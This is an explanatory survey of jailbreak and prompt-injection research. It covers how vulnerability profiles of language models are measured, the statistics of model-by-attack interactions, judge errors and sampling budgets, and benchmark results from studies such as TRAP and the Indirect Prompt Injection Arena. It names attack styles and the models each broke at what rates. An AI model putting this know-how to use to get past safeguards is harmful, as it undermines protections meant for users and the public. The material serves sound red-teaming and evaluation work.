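# Vulnerability fingerprints of language models across families, versions and fine-tunes

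## What a vulnerability profile is

Developers train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, including requests for help with a weapon or a fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its safety training should make it refuse. Models differ in how often jailbreaks succeed and in which ones work. A model's vulnerability profile lists how often each attack in a fixed set succeeds against it. Its vulnerability fingerprint is the part of that profile that distinguishes it from other models and reappears on a second measurement.

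Whether such fingerprints exist, and how long they last, matters in practice because a weakness found in one model may or may not be present in related models. Developers release small and large models under one name, replace them with new versions and patch weaknesses in between. Outsiders train released models further.

### How a model learns to refuse

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in text and other data, and picks up language, facts and skills in the process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the amount of data at billions or trillions of examples. One complete pretraining is called a training run, and it produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. The model learns to imitate demonstrations of good answers, and a reward signal favours the outputs that human raters prefer.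 The model mostly learns to refuse at this stage, from examples that decline harmful requests. Developers also construct their own attacks and train the model to withstand them. They need examples of a failure before they can train against it, so attackers keep finding new weaknesses and developers keep updating the model in response.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early account of why this leaves gaps and proposed two failure modes. With competing objectives, a prompt sets the model's training to be helpful and follow instructions against its training to be safe. With mismatched generalization, the prompt takes a form that pretraining covered but safety training did not, so the model understands the request but never learned to refuse it in that form. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the pair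 as the prominent hypothesis, but acknowledges that researchers do not understand well why a given safeguard fails under a given attack. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds evidence for mismatched generalization from attacks that combine several techniques.

This account explains why gaps exist, but it is less helpful in explaining why they differ between two models. Differences in training data cannot fully explain this, because Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that even models trained in separate runs on the same data had noticeably different weaknesses.

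Jailbreaks come in several styles. Role-play gives the model a character to play or puts the request in a story. Persuasion gives reasons to comply, such as an appeal to an authority or a good cause. Encoded text puts the request into a cipher or another form that the model can read but that safety training seldom covered. Gradual escalation starts with something harmless and builds up to the request over several turns. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts published attacks into seven types. Some of these are automated searches, in which a program or a second language model keeps revising a prompt until a version works. Many attacks use a template, which is fixed text that can hold many different harmful requests.

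### The model-by-attack table

A vulnerability profile is a model's set of attack success rates, one for each attack. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that a judge (a person, a rule or another model) counts as successful. In a table with models as rows and attacks as columns, each row is one model's profile.

The level of detail in a model's row depends on what each column covers. Xu and colleagues tested 10 models against 13 attack methods, with one column per method. Chang and colleagues gave each of 3,212 prompts its own column and sampled 20 responses per cell. A column for a whole method averages over many prompts, so two models can have the same role-play score even if they fail on different role-play prompts.

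A small invented table, with success rates in percent, is enough to show the main distinction:

| | Role-play | Persuasion | Encoding | Multi-turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 10 | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Model B | 10 | 40 | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Later version of A | 50 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 30 |

A model's level is how often attacks break it on average. Its pattern is which attacks break it more or less often than others. A and B have the same level, so a benchmark that published only averages would rank them as equally safe. But an attacker who used only role-play would succeed four times as often on A.

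Correlation measures how alike two patterns are. It runs from 1, when two rows rise and fall together, through 0 to −1, when one rises as the other falls. A and B correlate at −0.2. The later version of A breaks ten points more often in every column, but it correlates with the old A at exactly 1 because adding the same amount to every rate doesn't change the correlation. Multiplying every rate by the same positive number doesn't change it either. A model with double A's rates (80, 20, 10 and 50%) would also correlate with A at 1, although the gap between its best and worst columns is twice as wide.

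Real models can differ as sharply as A and B. In Xu and colleagues' table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both from early 2025, have nearly the same average attack success rate, 23.2% and 23.6%. GPTFuzzer, an attack that mutates stock templates, succeeded 1% of the time on Claude and 64% on Gemini. ReNeLLM, which disguises the request as some other task, succeeded 79.5% of the time on Claude and 27% on Gemini. Across all 13 attacks, the correlation between the two models' success rates is about 0.04. With only 13 attacks, one unusual result can change the correlation a lot, but gaps of more than 50 points in opposite directions are hard to explain by chance.

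*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case for models that take images as well as text. Its 16 models range in level from 2.17% for GPT-5 to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V. The study also varied one part of the attack at a time. Changing how the prompt framed the request shifted the attack success rate on InternVL3-8B by 88.3 points, while moving the instruction from text into a picture shifted it by only 4.6. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, the same changes shifted it by 35.3 and 50.5 points, and for GPT-5 by less than 9 points each. When attacks on a model almost never succeed, there is little room for a pattern to show, so the most robust models have the fingerprints that are hardest to see, at least on a test set this easy for them.

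### Splitting a cell into its parts

Any one cell mixes several things: the model may be weak in general, the attack may be strong against everybody, or this attack may suit this model. Statisticians have a standard way to pull them apart, which Mandel (1971), in *A New Analysis of Variance Model for Non-additive Data*, sets out for any two-way table. Applied to attacks, it reads:

**success rate = overall mean + model effect + attack effect + interaction + noise**

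The model effect is how far a model's average lies above or below the overall mean, which makes it the level again. The attack effect is the same thing for a column. The interaction is what remains in the cell once these are gone. To compute it, take the cell, subtract its row average and its column average, and add back the overall mean. For model A on role-play that gives 40 − 20 − 33.3 + 23.3 = 10. The whole invented table comes apart like this, in percentage points around an overall mean of 23.3:

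| | Model effect | Role-play | Persuasion | Encoding | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack effect | | +10 | 0 | −15 | +5 |
| Interaction, model A | −3.3 | +10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction, model B | −3.3 | −20 | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction, later version of A | +6.7 | +10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

Encoding works badly on all three models, so a low encoding rate doesn't identify any of them. The fingerprint is in the interaction term, which is the difference between the observed rate and the rate expected from the model's level and the attack's general strength. A and its later version have identical interaction terms, and B has the opposite ones. The same arithmetic on the table from Xu and colleagues gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an expected rate of about 31% under GPTFuzzer. Its observed rate is 1%, which is 30 points lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash has nearly the same expected rate, but its observed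 rate is 32 points above it.

An interaction is relative to the other models in the table. If B is removed, every interaction for A and its later version becomes zero, because the two differ only in level. This affects claims about families, because a weakness that all of one developer's models share appears as an interaction when the table includes other developers' models, but is part of the attack effect when the table holds only that family.

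A harder problem is that part of the interaction may be random error, as Mandel notes. To estimate how much from a single measurement of each cell, he splits the interaction into a series of terms, each a row factor times a column factor. He usually treats only one or two terms as real and the rest as error. This works if the real interaction is simple enough for so few terms to capture. A second measurement with fresh samples does not need that assumption, because only a real interaction reappears. This is why the second half of the definition of a fingerprint requires it to reappear.

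Whether a pattern has stayed the same can also depend on the scale used to measure it, especially when rates are near zero. Every rate rose by ten points in the later version of A, but going from 5 to 15% tripled the rate on encoding, while going from 40 to 50% raised the rate on role-play by a quarter. Researchers who model individual successes and failures usually work with odds (successes divided by failures), and on that scale A has become relatively more vulnerable to encoding. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) uses odds. Its statistical model has separate effects for the language model, the attack strategy and the type of input, plus an interaction between language model and type of input. It also allows for differences between individual prompts and between participants, and the prompts varied far more than the participants did (a standard deviation of 1.92 against 0.66,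 in log-odds).

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether an interaction exists. It studied prompt injection, a related kind of attack in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The study placed the same hostile text either in a software tool's output or in the tool's description, for 13 models. The location made little difference on average, with success rates of 37.5% and 31.5%, but it made a large difference for some models. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time with the text in the output and 74.6% with it in the description, while the rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models, which model was more vulnerable depended on the location.

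Sakib and colleagues then fitted the 6,830 attempts with and without a model-by-location interaction. Including the interaction improved the fit by 1036.4 on a statistic that would be around 12 if there were no interaction. The test overstates the evidence by treating attempts as independent when many share a task, but the improvement is large enough to allow for that. The model interacted even more strongly with what the hidden text asked the agent to do than with where the text was placed. The result does not necessarily carry over to jailbreaks, but it shows how a column effect close to zero can conceal large and opposite weaknesses.

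The split can be made finer. Of the prompts that Chang and colleagues used, 1,212 combine one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 templates. For each model separately, they estimated how strong each template is and how hard each request is to refuse, then subtracted both estimates. This removes the attack effect in the formula above and also the model's own weakness to particular templates. The remainder is specific to each pairing of template and request, so two models that still agree there have something quite detailed in common.

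### Three questions about the pattern

A fingerprint has to be stable. If a second test of the same model gives a different ranking of attacks, there is no fingerprint, and the other questions about it don't arise. A red team, which attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses before others do, would be choosing where to look based on noise. A company that deploys the model wants to know whether a filter against, say, gradual escalation addresses a lasting weakness or a chance result. For an attacker, stability means that an attack that took a long time to develop will keep working.

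Researchers want to know whether related models share a vulnerability profile in large part because testing each model takes so much work. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, point out that a proper evaluation often takes thousands of prompts, and that evaluators have to repeat it for every new set of weights, every fine-tune (a model made by further training a released one) and every change to the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot. If related models share a profile, a red team can test one and concentrate on the same weak points in the rest, and a company that builds on a published model can look up which weaknesses it has inherited. Attackers also gain, perhaps more, because they can practise on a downloadable related model without a provider watching them or banning their accounts.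 If related models do not share a profile, a clean result for one is poor evidence about the next. Chang and colleagues draw that conclusion for pretraining itself and suggest that a new run on the same data may need its own red-teaming.

A model's vulnerability profile can change when the model is updated. Suppose model A's rates change from 40, 10, 5 and 25% to 10, 10, 30 and 10%. The average falls from 20 to 15%, so the developer can truthfully announce a safer model, but encoded requests now succeed six times as often as before. This is a regression, a weakness that is new or worse in the later version. A company whose filters fit the old pattern would be exposed to it without having changed anything. A red team has to decide whether to rerun its old attacks on each version or start the search afresh, and the right choice depends on how much of the pattern survives an update. Helm and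 colleagues note that a defender must block a wide range of strategies while an attacker needs only one prompt that works, so an attacker benefits even if the success rate stays high for just one type of attack.

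## How a profile is measured

To fill one cell of a model-by-attack table, a tester chooses prompts, sets up the model, samples responses, has a judge score them and combines the scores into a rate. Each choice can change the rate by tens of percentage points, usually by different amounts for different attacks and models. These uneven shifts end up in the interaction term, so careless measurement can create a false fingerprint or hide a real one.

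### Choosing the prompts

An attack style covers many possible prompts, so a tester has to choose which ones represent it. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested how much this choice matters for an attack that uses encoded text, running 36 versions of it on the same 100 harmful requests. On Mistral-7B, the versions' success rates ranged from 0 to 81% with a mean of 16%, and at least one version worked for every request. A tester could therefore justify reporting 16, 81 or 100%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the mean was 3%, the best version reached 17%, and at least one version worked for 43% of the requests. The gap between the two models is therefore 13, 64 or 57 percentage points, depending on the measure. Maple and colleagues recommend publishing all three measures: the mean, the best version's success rate, and the share of requests for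 which at least one version worked.

The choice of requests used in the attack also matters. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines 160 requests from an earlier benchmark. Models had complied with 31 to 52% of them without any attack. Some were as harmless as a request for tips on using dating apps, and only one of the ten requests about political activities required an answer that would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety training.

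One remedy is to also send each request without the attack, as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) does to get a baseline for its measurements under attack. This baseline can differ a lot between models. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attacks on three small models and found that Vicuna-7B complied with 24% of the plain requests and Llama 2-7B with none. An attack that scored 44% on Vicuna had therefore raised the model's compliance rate by only 20 points.

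### Fixed prompts and adaptive attacks

A fixed test gives every model the same prompts, while an adaptive attack revises its prompts based on the target's responses, so each model receives different ones.

A detailed vulnerability profile needs a prompt-by-prompt comparison, which only a fixed test allows. But a low attack success rate on a fixed test shows only that the model resists those particular prompts, perhaps because it was trained on them. Chang and colleagues dropped benchmark prompts that overlapped with their models' safety training data, but outsiders can't run that check on a model whose training data is secret.

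An adaptive attack better shows how a model would hold up against a determined attacker, so it is a better measure of the model's level of vulnerability, but it is less useful for measuring the pattern of weaknesses. As with any score averaged over many prompts, two models can score the same without sharing a weakness. The score also depends on the quality of the search, including which helper model rewrote the prompts, how many rounds it had and when it stopped. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the same Qwen3-30B model guided one of the searches and marked the final responses, which may favour prompts whose responses it overrates.

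Many studies compromise by running the search against one model, freezing the prompts it finds and trying them on others. This makes the columns comparable again, but the prompts are biased because they were selected for breaking the first model. Other models will tend to look safer than they would if the search were run against each of them.

### The model's settings

Companies that build on a model usually give it a system prompt, which contains standing instructions about its role and manner. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary system prompts change how well jailbreaks work. They ran three automated attacks against seven open models without a system prompt, then resent the resulting attack prompts unchanged with system prompts that gave the models various personas and roles.

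One attack had a baseline success rate of 14% against Llama-2-13B. With fifteen role prompts from a public collection, none related to safety, the rate ranged from 4% for a performance engineer to 64% for a philosophy tutor. Personality descriptions could have effects just as large. A description of a conscientious person raised the same attack's success rate against Llama-2-7B from 2% to 58%, but under a different attack it left that model's rate at 16%.

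A tester can't correct for a role's effect by adding or subtracting a standard amount for each role. The creative writing coach raised Llama-2-7B's rate to 86%, the highest of any role, while the philosophy tutor raised it to only 24%. Across all 15 roles, the published rates for the 7B and 13B models correlate at about −0.1, so knowing which roles weaken one model doesn't help predict which weaken the other.

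The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. On two other sets of requests, Llama-2-7B's rate stayed at 0% with every persona. All seven models are also small, and most date from 2023 or 2024. Wording also affects the rate. When Park and colleagues tested ten rewrites of each personality description on Llama-2-13B, the agreeable persona's success rate rose from 6% with the original text to an average of 18.4% with the new ones. The five personas still kept the same order, from openness at the top to agreeableness at the bottom, so the meaning of the description matters too. A comparison of two models' profiles therefore needs the same system prompt for both, and even then the result may hold only for that prompt.

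Freezing the prompts doesn't seem to have distorted these results much. When the attack searched again with each persona in place, the rates differed from the frozen-prompt rates by at most 12 points.

Temperature also affects both the level and the pattern of a profile. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely next word, and at higher temperatures it more often picks a less likely one. Under one attack, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the baseline rate for Llama-2-7B from 2 to 20% and narrowed the differences between personas. Under another attack, those differences widened.

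### One response or many

At any temperature above 0, a model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often the result changes. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each received 876 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Each model answered every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random choices). A judge labelled each response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model.

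Changing only the seed flipped the decision for 7.8% of requests on average at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers can change the text even at temperature 0, where nothing random should remain. Qwen 2.5 7B wrote exactly the same response five times for only 17.6% of requests. Some flips also came from the judge, which occasionally gave different labels to identical responses.

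Part of the instability depends on how responses are labeled. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests that flipped fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority of all 20 in 92.5% of cases, but high agreement was likely because these models refused most of the requests nearly every time. A jailbreak that works on 40% of tries is much harder to measure from a single response.

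The typical error of a measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of responses. For a jailbreak with a true rate of 40%, one response gives a measured rate of either 0% or 100%. Twenty responses give an error of about 11 points, and a hundred give about 5. Averaging over prompts reduces the error in the same way, so 100 prompts with one response each can measure the average rate for an attack style to within about 5 points. One response per prompt may therefore be enough for a table with a column for each attack style, but a profile with a column for each prompt needs far more.

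### Mean and maximum

Testers who collect several responses to a prompt commonly combine the scores by taking either the mean or the maximum. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) used both in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They collected ten responses from each of 20 open models to each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts, and a judge scored every response from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. They call the mean of the ten scores the jailbreak's strength and the highest score its success.

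The mean and maximum scores of a prompt's responses can rank prompts in opposite orders. Suppose one prompt gets ten responses that each score 0.3, while another gets nine refusals and one response that scores 1. The first has the higher mean, 0.3 against 0.1, and the second has the higher maximum, 1 against 0.3. Angell and colleagues count a maximum of at least 0.5 as a success, so only the second prompt would count. The mean better describes how a model usually behaves, while the maximum is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying.

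A setting can also affect one measure but not the other. In tests on Llama 2 models, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the success rate per response stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it from almost zero to a small chance for others, which is enough to get a success when there are 49 tries.

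In the MLCommons benchmark, attack success rate means the share of responses that break the rules, but in many studies it means the share of requests that draw at least one such response.

### How the budget changes the comparison

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

**1 − (1 − p)^k**

Two attacks that succeed on 1% and 5% of tries look almost equally weak after a single try. After 100 tries their success rates are 63% and 99%. The table shows the same calculation for four attacks on one imaginary model:

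| Success per try | After 1 try | After 10 tries | After 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | 100% |

With one try, the last attack stands out and the first two are hard to tell apart. With 100 tries, the last two are the same and the first two are more than 50 points apart. These two profiles of the same model would correlate poorly. Testers who compare two models need the same budget of tries for both, and preferably results at several budgets.

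Published comparisons don't always meet this condition. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study that reported 89% success for its own method, using the best of 392 responses per request, and 31% for a rival, using a single response. Nguyen and colleagues show that changing the budget can reverse a result. On Vicuna, an attack that keeps rewriting the request beat one that wraps it in nested fiction by 64% to 32% when the first had up to 25 responses and the second had one. When both had at most five, the nested-fiction attack won by 66% to 16%. The rewriting attack had also been cut from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

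The formula applies to one prompt at a time and can give the wrong answer when used with an average over many prompts. If half of the prompts succeed on 2% of tries and the other half never do, the average per try is 1%, but 100 tries bring success on only 43% of prompts, not the 63% the formula gives. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) models how success rates differ between prompts for attacks that send many random variations of a request. Five numbers per language model, fitted to data from up to 100 variations, predicted the success rate for as many as 10,000.

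The spread differed widely between models. A prompt one standard deviation easier than the typical one succeeded about 6.6 times as often per try on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only about twice as often on Gemma-2-9B. Two models with equal attack success rates on the first try can therefore have different rates over repeated tries. Neither the formula nor Biroli's model covers adaptive attacks, because each try depends on earlier failures and so the tries aren't independent.

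### Who decides what counts as success

Some judges are refusal detectors, which check only whether the model declined. The simplest ones search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count every response without one as a success. Content judges check whether the response gives harmful help, and are usually language models with written instructions. StrongREJECT, a common example, scores refusals as zero and rates other responses by how specific and convincing they are. There is no standard judge. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists seven well-known attack studies whose criteria for success include the absence of refusal words, harmfulness, and a breach of one company's policy.

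The choice of scoring method can decide which attack looks strongest. One attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. Its success rate was 96.0% when scored with a list of refusal phrases and 2.7% when scored by a content judge that followed the StrongREJECT instructions. In 31 of 50 responses, Vicuna only translated the request back into English, which is not a refusal but doesn't help anyone do harm.

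Switching between the phrase list and the content judge gives each model an almost unrelated profile. Across the eight attacks in the published table, the rates from the two judges correlate at −0.02 for Llama 2, 0.06 for Vicuna and 0.14 for Qwen3. Yet the correlation between Llama 2 and Qwen3 is about the same under both judges, 0.67 and 0.66. Estimates from eight attacks are rough, but the example shows that two models can have similar profiles on a measure that has little to do with harm.

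Content judges agree with people more often than phrase lists do. Park and colleagues had three experts label 100 responses and found that GPT-4 agreed with them 92% of the time, while a phrase list agreed 62% of the time. The phrase list counted 53% of the failed attacks as successes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges that use more elaborate methods on 400 labelled responses. The best, JADES, splits the harmful request into smaller questions and checks the response against each. It was right 92.3% of the time and counted 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes.

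Judging responses is harder without the obvious refusals. On a second set of 330 responses with no such refusals, only 64.7% of the successes reported by JailbreakBench's judge were real. A judge's accuracy may also depend on the language model it runs on. Huang and colleagues reported 97.3% accuracy for their judge on that set, but when Mu ran it on a different language model, it did worse than JADES, which scored 95.2%.

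A judge's mistakes matter more when each request gets many attempts, because one false alarm makes a whole series of refusals count as a success. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of failures at random, the formula above gives a 99% chance of at least one false success in 100 failed responses. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 plain requests 100 times. The share of requests with at least one success was 100% by the phrase list, 80% by a trained classifier and 50% by the content judge. A rough check by hand put it at 42%.

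### When judge errors look like kinship

For a single response per prompt, Chouldechova and colleagues write the rate that a judge reports as

**reported rate = hit rate × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)**

The hit rate is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and the false alarm rate is the share of failures that it labels as successes. In one example, two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if, for instance, the judge has a hit rate of 76% and a false alarm rate of 16% on the first model's responses, and rates of 90% and 30% on the second's.

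Errors of this kind distort the level but not necessarily the pattern. If the hit and false alarm rates are the same for every prompt, the reported rate is the true rate multiplied by one constant and increased by another, so correlations don't change. The errors distort the pattern when they depend on what the response looks like.

This is a particular problem when comparing related models, because they often respond in nearly the same words. Suppose two fine-tunes of one model refuse certain requests by telling a story in which a character declines to explain, and the judge mistakes the story for compliance. Both profiles then show a false weakness on the same prompts, while the profile of an unrelated model that declines with a plain apology does not. The comparison overstates how many weaknesses the fine-tunes share and how much the unrelated model differs from them. Chang and colleagues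 labelled some of their responses by hand to rule out this explanation for their results.

### Comparing two noisy profiles

Two measurements of the same model won't correlate at 1, because each contains its own sampling noise. This noise also makes different models look less alike than they are, especially when there are few responses per prompt. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this, which Chang and colleagues apply to vulnerability profiles.

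The correction requires the reliability of each profile, which is the expected correlation between two equally large measurements of the same model. Chang and colleagues estimate it without repeating the test. They split the 20 responses to each prompt into odd-numbered and even-numbered ones, calculate a profile from each half and correlate the two. This correlation, h, is lower than the reliability of the full profile because each half contains only ten responses per prompt. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2h/(1 + h), adjusts for this. For example, if h is 0.67, the full profile has a reliability of 0.80.

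Noise spreads out the values in each profile but, since it is independent between the two, adds nothing to what they have in common. The observed correlation is therefore the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the reliabilities. Dividing by that square root gives the corrected correlation:

**corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)**

If two profiles correlate at 0.70 and have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90, the correction divides 0.70 by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, about 0.85, which gives 0.825. The two models are a good deal more alike than the raw correlation suggests, but noise doesn't explain all of the difference between them.

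The correction is hard to trust when profiles are very noisy. If two profiles each have a reliability of 0.30, an observed correlation of 0.30 between them is corrected to 1, and a small error in any of the three numbers would change the result a lot. Robust models are especially prone to this problem because when nearly all of a model's rates are close to zero, most of the variation between its prompts is due to chance.

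The correction also removes only noise that differs between the two halves. If a judge misreads the same kind of response every time, the error appears in both halves and counts as reliable signal. The same goes for the effects of an unusual system prompt. A highly reliable measurement can be repeated under the same conditions but may still be wrong.

Chance causes a different problem when testers pick out a model's worst weaknesses. The prompts with the highest measured rates are partly there by chance, so their true rates tend to be lower. A second model tested on these prompts doesn't get the same chance inflation, so it looks safer even if the two models are identical. Chang and colleagues avoid this by selecting the prompts using half of the first model's responses and calculating its rates from the other half.

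Unrelated models can have similar profiles because of the attack effect. A corrected correlation of 0.8 between related models is therefore evidence of a shared fingerprint only if unrelated models, tested on the same prompts with the same judge and settings, correlate clearly less.

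## What nearly all models have in common

Some attacks work on most models and others on almost none. These differences in difficulty are the attack effect described earlier, and because models share them, they can't be part of a fingerprint. They also affect how attacks transfer between models, and the resulting transfer pattern is easy to mistake for a fingerprint.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) includes an early measurement of whether the same harmful requests are hard to jailbreak on different models. The attack makes small random changes to a request's spelling and capitalization and resends it until a version works or 10,000 have failed. Because the attack has no fixed template, the number of tries mostly reflects how hard the request itself is. Hughes and colleagues ranked 159 requests by this number for each model. For most pairs of models, the rank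 correlation (a correlation that uses only the order) was between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, one ranking accounts for about half of the variation in the other.

The true agreement is probably higher, because the number of tries needed to break a model depends heavily on luck. If a request breaks a model on 1% of tries, the first success comes after 100 tries on average, with a standard deviation of about 100. Even prompts that had succeeded worked again only 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro when resent at temperature 1.

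The exception was a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when it moves toward harmful output. Its ranking correlated with the others at only 0.3 to 0.5. The attack eventually succeeded on 52% of requests, about the same as the 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a low success rate probably doesn't explain the weak correlation. The defence seems to have changed which requests are hard.

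### One number for each model and each attack

The simplest description of shared difficulty gives each language model one number for its weakness and each attack one number for its difficulty. The statistician Georg Rasch developed the formula for school tests, where the chance of a correct answer depends on the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. *RIDE* (2025) applies it to language models that solve mathematics problems. For attacks it becomes:

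**success probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(weakness − difficulty))**

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. An attack succeeds half the time when its difficulty equals the model's weakness, and each extra point of weakness multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7. The log-odds of success equal weakness minus difficulty, which is the earlier split of a cell into a model effect and an attack effect, without the interaction.

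If the formula held exactly, there would be no fingerprints. The order of attacks from easiest to hardest would be the same for every model, as would the order of models from weakest to strongest for every attack. Two models with equal weakness would have identical profiles apart from sampling noise. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) proves that, under the Rasch formula, the outcomes on any two test questions correlate positively across test takers, so a negative correlation may mean that a question is faulty. A negative correlation between two attacks would mean that the models that best resist one tend to be the most vulnerable to the other, which the formula can't explain.

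An example with two models and two kinds of attack shows what the formula implies for transfer:

| | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model (weakness 2) | 88.1% | 50.0% | 69.0% |
| Strong model (weakness −2) | 11.9% | 1.8% | 6.9% |

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 attacks of each difficulty once on each model. The weak model breaks on 1,381 of them and the strong model on 137. For attacks of equal difficulty, success on one model is independent of success on the other, so the expected number that break both is 1,000 × 0.881 × 0.119 plus 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.018, or about 114.

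The transfer rate is 83% (114 out of 137) from the strong model to the weak one, and 8% (114 out of 1,381) in the other direction. The rates differ tenfold even though neither model has any weakness specific to it.

Both transfer rates have the same numerator, the number of attacks that break both models. So if both models are tested on the same attacks, the ratio of the two rates equals the ratio of the models' levels. This is true whatever the models' patterns are, so asymmetric transfer is not evidence of a fingerprint.

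The formula also explains why attacks that break strong models transfer better to third models. These attacks are more likely to be easy against any model. In the example, 87% of the attacks that broke the strong model were of the easier kind, compared with 64% of those that broke the weak one. A third model with weakness 0 would break on 45% of the attacks that broke the strong model and 36% of those that broke the weak one.

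### The same attacks on six web agents

In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested six models on the same 630 attacks, so the results can be compared directly with the formula. The models worked as agents on copies of six well-known websites, doing ordinary tasks such as reading email. Each page contained hostile text with a button or link, and an attack counted as successful if the agent clicked it. The texts combined seven principles of persuasion with five methods of manipulating language models.

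GPT-5 was the most robust model, with 80 successful attacks against it (13%), and DeepSeek-R1 was the least, with 273 (43%). The attacks that broke GPT-5 worked on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average, while those that broke DeepSeek-R1 worked on the others only 39.1% of the time. Seventy-one attacks broke both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They make up 88.8% of the attacks that broke GPT-5 and 26.0% of those that broke DeepSeek-R1, so the gap between these two transfer rates comes entirely from the different totals.

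Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker can develop attacks against the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones. This is true of the attacks that succeed against the most robust agent, but far fewer succeed against it than against weaker agents. Testing all 630 attacks on either GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1 would uncover the same 71 that work on both.

The number of shared attacks is more informative than the asymmetry. If success on GPT-5 were unrelated to success on DeepSeek-R1, about 35 attacks would have broken both (80 × 273 / 630). Twice that many did, so an attack that broke one model was more likely to break the other.

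The type of control the agent had to click accounts for part of this. Across all six models, 77.5% of successful attacks used a button rather than a link. The main benchmark gave different tasks different controls, so Korgul and colleagues also ran a paired test with 35 texts on a single email task. Attacks succeeded 46% of the time with buttons and 6% with links on both GPT-OSS-120B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 66% and 9% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap in log-odds is about 2.6 for the first two models and 3.0 for Gemini, which is close to the constant gap the Rasch formula assumes.

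Some attacks may have failed because the agent was too poor at using websites to follow them, so a low attack success rate doesn't always mean that a model recognized the attacks. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, clicked in only 17% of cases, but it also completed only 22% of its tasks when there was no attack.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test with human attackers, a public competition that the company Gray Swan held under the name Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They hid prompt injections in the emails, code and web pages that an agent read. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without any sign of it in the agent's final answer to the user.

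The participants succeeded 8,648 times across 41 scenarios. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues then selected 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and reran them on the original 13 models and two more. Four models that can't process images received only 2,449 of them.

| Attacks that had broken | Number | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
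|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% |
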